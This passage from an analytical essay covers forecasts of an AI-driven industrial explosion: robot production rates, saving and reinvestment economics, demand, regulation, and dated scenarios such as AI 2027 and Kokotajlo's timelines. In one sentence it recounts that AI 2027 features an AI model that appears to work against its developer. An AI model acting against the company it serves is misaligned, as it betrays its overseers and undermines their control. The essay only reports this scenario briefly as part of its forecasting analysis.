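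The estimates are also yearly production rates, and the number of robots in use would lag behind them. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, manufacturers would have made about 7.5 million robots over that period. They would have made fewer if most of the growth came late, as Denain and Rivière expect.

On the path Binder calculates for the American economy, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. World production at the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range could match that if it kept growing at the same rate into 2031, but only if nearly all of the robots went to the United States. Robot production would therefore probably have to double several more times before robots could do most of the work in a worldwide industrial explosion. At one doubling every seven months, going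 from 10 million to a billion robots a year would take almost four more years.

### Robots building robots, and better management

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help make more robots. Including them would raise the estimate, but mainly after the first few waves of production, when there are enough capable robots to matter. A small share of these robots could staff the assembly lines. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 robots working around the clock, or 1% of a year's output at 10 million, could do the work of 440,000 people. Staffing the assembly lines alone would add little, because assembly workers are not scarce. Robots would speed up production much more if they built factories and made reducers and sensors.

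The study also assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion. Superhuman AI management would raise the estimate too, and could do so from the start because it doesn't require robots. AI could plan factories, find suppliers and direct human workers, as in the first stage of Forethought's scenario. If it opened new factories six months earlier, and production was doubling every seven months, the production rate at the end of 2030 would be about 80% higher.

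AI might also get more out of existing plants. Davidson and Hadshar expect better planning and organisation to triple output. If AI achieved that gain at reducer makers, the limit would rise from 500,000 to 1.5 million humanoids a year without any new plants. Binder estimates that better management would increase output by about 12%, which would raise the limit only to 560,000.

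## Who would reinvest, and who would want the output

Denain and Rivière's estimate begins with a surge in demand for robots, and Binder's growth rates depend on continued demand for more factories. Without such demand, capacity sits idle, as some of FANUC's has.

The demand objection is that an automated economy would soon run short of buyers. Companies make things to sell, but people's wants grow slowly, and few households need twice as much furniture every year. If machines do all the work, most people also lose the wages they would have spent on these goods.

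In a viral essay of February 2026, James Van Geelen of Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah imagined a slump in which office workers lose their jobs while the owners of computing power grow rich (as summarised by Brady, 2026). They called the result "Ghost GDP", which Fortune (2026) explains as output that never circulates through the consumer economy. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied with labour market data, including a rise in software jobs, but data from 2026 can't show what will happen once machines can do everything.

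The objection combines three questions: whether output could grow without more consumer demand, whether the owners of the machines would choose to reinvest, and whether everyone else would let them.

### Factories that sell to factories

In the two-industry example used to explain Binder's calculation, the steel mills and machine factories are the only customers, and output still doubles in about nine months. Spending on new machines is also demand, and it can replace consumer spending as long as owners keep investing.

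Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, worked out what it would take for AI to shrink the economy and explained it in a 2026 interview with Patel. The income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital. Output falls only if the owners no longer want anything more and also stop investing. Imas finds high unemployment plausible, but not this combination.

The reader of Part 1 who asked who would buy a car every other day got a similar answer from another commenter, who compared the automated economy to the computer game Factorio. In the game, a player builds ever larger factories on an alien planet, whether or not the local creatures want the products. The reader objected that the question was about a world in which people stay in control. The commenter suggested that such people might want unlimited output for an arms race, or to remake the world to fit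 a religion or ideology.

So growth without consumers is possible, but it needs investors with a reason to keep reinvesting. It could also be fragile, because if owners began to doubt they would ever use the extra capacity, they would cancel machine orders, and an economy that made mostly machines would lose most of its sales.

### How much owners would save

Net investment in the United States is about 4% of GDP. In an economy that could grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, reinvesting the same share would produce growth of about 3% a year. An industrial explosion therefore requires people to save far more than they do now.

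Economists have a standard rule for how much they would save. Suppose an owner consumes one unit less today and invests it in machines, which return an extra r units over the next year. A unit of consumption next year is worth less to the owner than one today. Impatience reduces its value by p, and being richer reduces it by a further e × g, where g is the growth rate of consumption and e measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Owners save more until the return just makes up for both, so that r = p + e × g, or

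g = (r − p) / e.

With r = 0.8, p = 0.02 and e = 1.5, consumption and output grow at 0.52 per year and double in 16 months. With a return of 5% and p and e unchanged, the same rule gives growth of 2% a year, about what rich countries have now. People are equally patient in both cases, so growth is faster in the automated economy because the return on saving is sixteen times as high.

| How fast extra consumption loses value (e) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time of output | Share of net output reinvested |
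|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 11 months | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 16 months | 65% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 21 months | 49% |
| 3.3 | 0.24 | About 3 years | 30% |
| 10 | 0.08 | About 9 years | 10% |

According to Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates of e range from about 1 to 2, and more than 200 economists surveyed gave an average of 1.35. When Binder applies the rule to his growth rates with construction lags and costlier mining, output doubles in about 2.2 years at emergency hours and 1.2 years if the machines never stop. These results fit an e of 1.5 and a p of about 0.1. Such a high p could make sense if people feared that a war or another disaster would keep them from enjoying their savings.

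In a simpler example from Binder, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, and so does the supply of goods and services to people. Heavy saving would therefore not feel like austerity for long. At a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year, people who reinvested 80% of net output would at first consume far less than people who reinvested half, but they would be consuming more in just under four years.

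The rule is a weak guide to actual behaviour, because the estimates of e come from people whose incomes grow by a few per cent a year. Binder writes in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving during such an explosion. He therefore tries several fixed saving rates for the years when today's economy is being converted, never letting consumption fall below its present level. Without construction lags, the first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years if as much as possible is saved, 2.6 years if half of output is saved, and just under six years if a fifth is saved. Saving more than about 70% doesn't make growth any faster, because the industries that make machines can't expand more quickly.

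### When people have enough

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings, which would take five and a half years at 20 months each. After that, growth would depend on new wants or on owners who invest for other reasons.

New wants have appeared before. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist of the distant past who, considering only the goods of the time, might predict that people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But people found many other things to buy. Patel gives the more recent example of Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although the world now has much more computing power. The chips became more useful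 as AI models improved.

Machines may be unable to satisfy some wants. Imas found in an experiment that people would pay much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by an AI. If people mainly want more human company, care and performance, manufactured goods could lose value faster than consumption as a whole.

Suppose that goods and human services combine with an elasticity of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, and that the supply of human services is fixed. Once goods are plentiful, their e is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. By the saving rule, the output of goods then doubles about every three years instead of every 16 months. That is still more than ten times as fast as in an economy that grows at 2% a year.

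Investors would experience this loss of value as falling prices. In Trammell's example, one robot can turn into 100 robots within a year, a return of about 10,000% measured in robots. But if robot prices fall fast enough, the owner may be able to buy hardly any more ballet performances than before. With an elasticity of 0.3, goods get cheaper relative to human services at a rate of 0.78 per year. This cancels almost all of the 0.80 return, and the remaining 0.02 just compensates owners for waiting. The fall in prices and the higher e are the same effect, so subtracting both from growth would count it twice.

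### Competition as a reason to invest

Binder expects owners to reinvest more than the saving rule implies, because they compete. He imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 per year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. It could turn that output into weapons without needing workers to make them, so even a country with a small population could become a major military power.

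This example applies to economies that have already converted to making machines. By Binder's own figures, saving everything instead of half during the conversion brings the first doubling of energy output forward by only about two months. A country could therefore let its people consume a good deal in the first few years without falling far behind. Starting late would set it back much more, since a rival with a two-year lead has four times the output if output doubles every year.

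A country with nuclear weapons or a strong ally also does not have to match its rival's output. Countries already save at very different rates, and the low savers have not had to catch up, but this history is a poor guide to an automated economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain that saving less would permanently lower growth under full automation, though it does not when growth comes from labour-saving technology. The gap in output between high savers and low savers would keep widening.

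Competition among individual owners works more slowly. Suppose 1% of the machines belong to people who reinvest everything, and the rest to people who reinvest half. At the growth rates in Binder's example, the first group needs eleven and a half years to own as much as the second, whose stock has by then grown a hundredfold. So an industrial explosion can start without a few obsessive investors, but they could keep it going after most people have enough.

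In the past, such fortunes rarely lasted. Heirs squandered them, or founders left them to charities that spent them. Trammell and Patel expect family trusts, and perhaps AI managers bound to a fixed policy, to preserve fortunes better. American foundations must spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if the assets earned many times as much. Imas is more doubtful, arguing that people usually accumulate wealth for status and eventually spend it, though he accepts that a few exceptions could be enough if wealth were very concentrated.

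### Who could afford the goods

The tenfold increase in output would meet existing wants, but those wants create demand only if people can pay. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate. Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would add much to the value of ordinary houses, since a house in Kansas City doesn't help to make robots.

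A commenter on Part 1 worried that during the transition, wages could fall while the boom raised the prices of energy and materials. Interest rates could also rise, so people who had moved to worse-paid jobs might be unable to refinance their debts. Trammell argues that after the transition even small savings would buy a lot, because returns would be high or machine-made goods would be cheap, but this would help only people who still had savings.

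Poverty on this scale would not stop factories from multiplying, because the owners' investment could replace the workers' consumption as a source of demand. But if only the owners could buy things, consumer demand would run out well before output had grown tenfold, and further growth would depend on the owners' wish to accumulate more wealth.

Governments could give people purchasing power through taxes. If a tax took half the return on capital and the government spent the money on consumption, the saving rule would give growth of (0.4 − 0.02)/1.5, or 0.25 per year. Output would double in 2.7 years instead of 16 months. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared out equally, would not discourage saving, because people would pay it whether they spent now or later. But Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, because the flat tax would still let ownership become more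 concentrated. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) notes that their argument involves many separate issues, including how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax.

### Whether people would allow it

A public that disliked the results could try to regulate the robots instead. Imas cites an observation that a rise of two percentage points in unemployment is enough to transform politics. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

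Fast growth would also make it easier for capital to escape taxes. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal holdings in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At an interest rate of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100%, this takes a year. Other countries can punish tax havens today because the havens' economies are small, but a country that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow those trying to sanction it.

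If a country with 1% of the world's industry doubled its output every year while the others stood still, it would need more than six years to match their combined output. During that time the others could refuse to sell it chips and machine tools, or threaten force. Mines, power stations and factories are also hard to hide. An agreement among the largest industrial countries to limit reinvestment could therefore work for some time. The arms race gives them a reason to want one, because if two rivals both reinvest everything, neither gains more on the other than if both reinvest half.

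Citizens might lose influence over the decision as automation advanced. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people because it doesn't need their taxes. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, partly because people no longer needed for production might still cause enough disruption to demand a say. But voters would have the most power over an industrial explosion at its start, while governments still needed them as taxpayers and soldiers.

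## AI 2027's robot economy and other dated forecasts

Most proponents describe how an industrial explosion would begin without saying when. The best-known exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027. In October, a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI model that seems to be working against the company. The robot build-out begins in 2028 in both of the scenario's endings, whether OpenBrain races ahead or slows down.

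### From car factories to a million robots a month

The slowdown ending describes the factories in more detail. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The United States and China announce special economic zones with little red tape, and OpenBrain starts buying car plants. American plants make about a million cars a month, and the scenario assumes that a tenth of those plants could make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, so it can pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. By May, the new robots are at least as dexterous as people in most kinds of movement. Production is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

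In the race ending, people who have lost their jobs move to the zones, where AI tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build factories, as in Shulman's scenario. Most of the new capacity goes to building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. If the zones were fully self-sufficient, their economy would double in about a year, but at first it grows faster because it can buy supplies and old equipment from the human economy.

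In AI 2027's slowdown ending, production reaches 12 million robots a year within about five months of the first factory purchases. These robots include driverless vehicles and factory machines, many of which are stationary, so the figure isn't directly comparable with an estimate for humanoids. The pace is still much faster than in Epoch's estimate, in which Denain and Rivière thought that more than 15 million humanoids a year would be hard to reach three years after a surge in demand.

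Raw materials would not prevent this. By Shulman's figures, a car has about as much mass as 16 robots, so a tenth of the American car industry handles enough material for 1.6 million robots a month. Gearboxes and construction time are bigger problems.

In an appendix, *AI 2027* compares the build-out to the Second World War, when car plants switched to making planes and tanks, and guesses that superintelligent managers could do this about five times faster. At that speed, converting a plant like Ford's in Louisville would take seven to nine weeks instead of eight to ten months. The scenario cites a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. It takes this "with a massive grain of salt", which is justified because a data centre consists largely of equipment that suppliers already make in quantity,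 whereas makers of robot gearboxes would first have to expand their own plants.

The appendix also estimates how long a car factory takes to make its own weight in cars. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. If it weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in less than five months.

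This comparison leaves out the mills and power stations that supply the plant. Binder's later calculation includes them and still gives a doubling time of about a year. The growth rate therefore has better support now than when the scenario was published, but Binder's calculation is not evidence for the 2028 date.

Later events in the race ending require much faster growth. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and factories then spread across the prairies and icecaps. If the zones' output doubled once a year, it would be less than three times as high in mid-2030 as at the end of 2028. According to the appendix, growth in the story accelerates about thirtyfold over a few years. That would shorten the world economy's doubling time from 20 years to about eight months, but output would still grow only about fivefold in the 18 months to mid-2030.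 To cover the prairies, the robot economy would have to double in weeks. According to the appendix, this is eventually possible because some plants and insects double that fast.

The web version of *AI 2027* warns, just before the two endings, that the story now depends on guesses about AI more capable than the best humans. It compares making such guesses to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

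### How the dates have moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, his median was 2029, and he gave AGI an 80–90% chance of arriving within ten years.

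Kokotajlo moved his dates later partly because his team had improved its model of AI progress. METR had also found that AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down, even though the programmers thought they were working faster, and this made him doubt AI companies' reports of large gains. The METR result is now a weaker reason for later dates. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code, which they would be unlikely to do if AI still slowed them down.

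In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not delay it. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do. Kokotajlo presented it to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) as a proposal rather than a prediction, so 2030 is not necessarily his new median forecast.

The forecast about robots has changed much less. In the 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo still expected companies to convert car factories and hire unskilled workers whom AI would coach by phone. He expected the robot economy to follow superintelligence within months. He thought AI would learn to control robots very quickly but that making enough of them would take longer. As an upper limit on speed, he suggested doubling every few weeks, as grass does, or even every few hours, as algae do. But grass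 makes only more grass, so the comparison has the same weakness as Forethought's comparison with duckweed.

Growth is fast even in AI Futures Project's second scenario, where governments agree to limit robot production. According to a footnote quoted by one reader, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months. The group has therefore moved the start of rapid growth back by two or three years, but still expects it to happen.

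### Other forecasts

Few forecasts give both a date and a speed.

| Author | Date made | Trigger | Start of the loop | Early speed | Later speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | 2023–2024 | AI that does research better than people | More likely than not within 20 years | Robots double in under a year | Robots double in months |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI better than top experts, late 2027 or early 2028 | 2028 | Robot economy doubles in a year or less | Perhaps weeks |
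| Kokotajlo, to Rodriguez | September 2025 | Superintelligence, median 2029 | Within months | Not stated | Upper limit of weeks or hours |
| Brooks | 2025 | None assumed | Not stated; first profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity after 2035 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Davidson and MacAskill, for Forethought | January 2026 | AI that can direct human workers | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly weekly doubling |
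| Jones and Tonetti | 2026 | Automation continues at its past pace | Not stated | GDP grows about 2.5% a year in 2075 | 19% a year in the very long run |
| Bayesian Investor | 2026 | Robots match a typical labourer around 2030 | Not stated | Economy grows at least 30% a year by 2040 | Not stated |
| Binder | August 2026 | AGI, date unknown | After AGI | First doubling of output takes several years | About a year, then faster |

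On the Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion, which could let a country win the industrial race even after losing the race to AGI. A government that could force its citizens to save might catch up with a rival that started earlier.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought sufficiently capable AI might take 10 to 20 years. They later appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in an episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In it, they compare the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because each singles out one of many changes. Their later date for AGI is consistent with their earlier view that explosive growth is about as likely as not once AI can do most tasks.

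Epoch published its April 2026 report together with a series of robotics questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. On a related question, forecasters there gave a 74% chance, as of 21 July, that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would be available for $20,000 by 2030. Several humanoids already cost less than that, so the uncertainty is mostly about learning. Forecasters also estimated, as of 4 July, that household robots would meet 3.71 of the site's criteria for widespread use in the United States before 2033.

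A question about jobs would be a better guide to robots' effect on the economy. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* compares future American employment in these jobs with 2025, and had 35 forecasters by 8 August. But none of these questions is about when robots will build robot factories. A cheap robot that learns household chores could be on sale for years before that happened.

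### Where the disagreement comes from

The time until the start date has three parts: the wait until AI can do cognitive work, the wait from then until robots can do manual work, and the wait from then until there are enough robots to matter. This example assumes that 20 million robots are enough. The American economy passes that number around the fourth year on Binder's path.

| Wait | Short value | Long value | Difference |
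|---|---|---|---|
| For AI that can do cognitive work | 3 years | 24 years | 21 years |
| For capable robots | 3 months | 15 years | 15 years |
| For 20 million of them | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years |
| Total from late 2026 | About 4 years | 45 years | 41 years |

The short values come from Kokotajlo and his team. In the interview, Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median for AI's arrival. The three months are the time between February and May 2028 in the slowdown ending. If makers started at a million robots a month and doubled production every year, they would need about 13 months to make 20 million, reaching that total in early 2031.

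The long wait for AI ends in 2050, which Binder mentions as a possible date for AGI. The 15 years for robots is the time between Waymo's first cars on public roads and the ride Holson bought in 2024. The six years for production is based on the lowest of Denain and Rivière's "clearly achievable" rates. Production would rise from 200,000 robots a year to 1.5 million in three years and, if it kept growing at that rate, would reach 20 million in a little over six years. Adding these periods to 2050 puts the date in the early 2070s.

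The wait for AI accounts for about half of the difference, and its real share is probably larger because engineers are already working on robots and will not wait for AGI. If capable robots are 15 years away, they will be ready in 2041, nine years before AI in the long case. The total then falls from 45 years to 30, and the wait for AI accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining difference. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario than *AI 2027*, includes this kind of overlap, with household robots reaching the reliability and adoption of Waymo's 2025 cars between 2028 and 2030, while AI is still a small part of the economy. Binder considers a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about AGI.

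The wait between AGI and capable robots also depends on how AGI is defined. Binder's AGI can operate robots by definition, so the wait after it is short. An AI that could do only office work might arrive earlier, but the wait for capable robots would then be longer. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore expect robot factories at the same time.

The waits could also depend on each other. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a view in which AI needs more chips to improve, and society needs time to build chip factories. On this view, AI gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy and uses the extra output to improve again, over decades. *AI 2027* rejects this because researchers can make better use of the chips they have, and about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But chip supply was also growing over that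 period, so the record doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve without more chips.

Some sceptics' doubts depend more on robots than on when AGI arrives. Cotra thinks AI that can sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while Lee, who debated her, thinks it might never happen. His objections about worn motors and unwritten knowledge would apply even if AI mastered all office work next year. Different expected dates for AGI explain most of the spread in forecasts among people who expect robots to follow quickly, but they don't explain why others expect no industrial explosion at all.

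### Robot forecasts that have come due

Past forecasts provide some evidence about these waits. In the most ambitious, Hanson projected that the world economy would start growing far faster around 2025, which did not happen. The 20-year programme proposed to NASA in 1980 did not lead to a self-replicating factory either.

Robot makers have also set targets well above what they produce. Agility's RoboFab makes at most 5% of its target, based on figures from Denain and Rivière. *AI 2027* assumes that several technology companies, such as Tesla, will have produced large fleets of robots by 2027, and that data from these fleets will help train better robots. Tesla had not sold its Optimus robot to the public by March 2026. The assumption could still come true without Tesla, since Chinese makers have shipped tens of thousands of humanoids this year. But many of those robots work as entertainers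 or guides and collect little data on factory work.

Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 also looks too high, since makers are on course for about 54,000. The bank may have overestimated costs too. It estimated that the parts and materials for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030 (Fortune, 2026), but Unitree's accounts imply that it already made its humanoids for about $9,000 each in 2025. However, Unitree's robots are small, and the bank may have had larger ones in mind.

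Other forecasts underestimated robotics. Companies installed at least 100,000 more industrial robots in 2025 than Deloitte had expected, and Holson cut his minimum timeline for home robots by nine years after robots quickly passed his household test. State of AI explains that its forecast about humanoids was right about the product but failed because it was wrong about investment, which rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025.

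These examples are too few for a statistical test, but the errors follow a pattern. Forecasters underestimated demonstrations and investment, and were too optimistic about how soon companies would make robots in large numbers. This is a reason to doubt that capable robots would follow AI within three months, though no robot maker has yet had the help of an AI that could do all cognitive work. State of AI now looks for evidence of real progress in contract renewals, the hours robots work and how often people have to step in.
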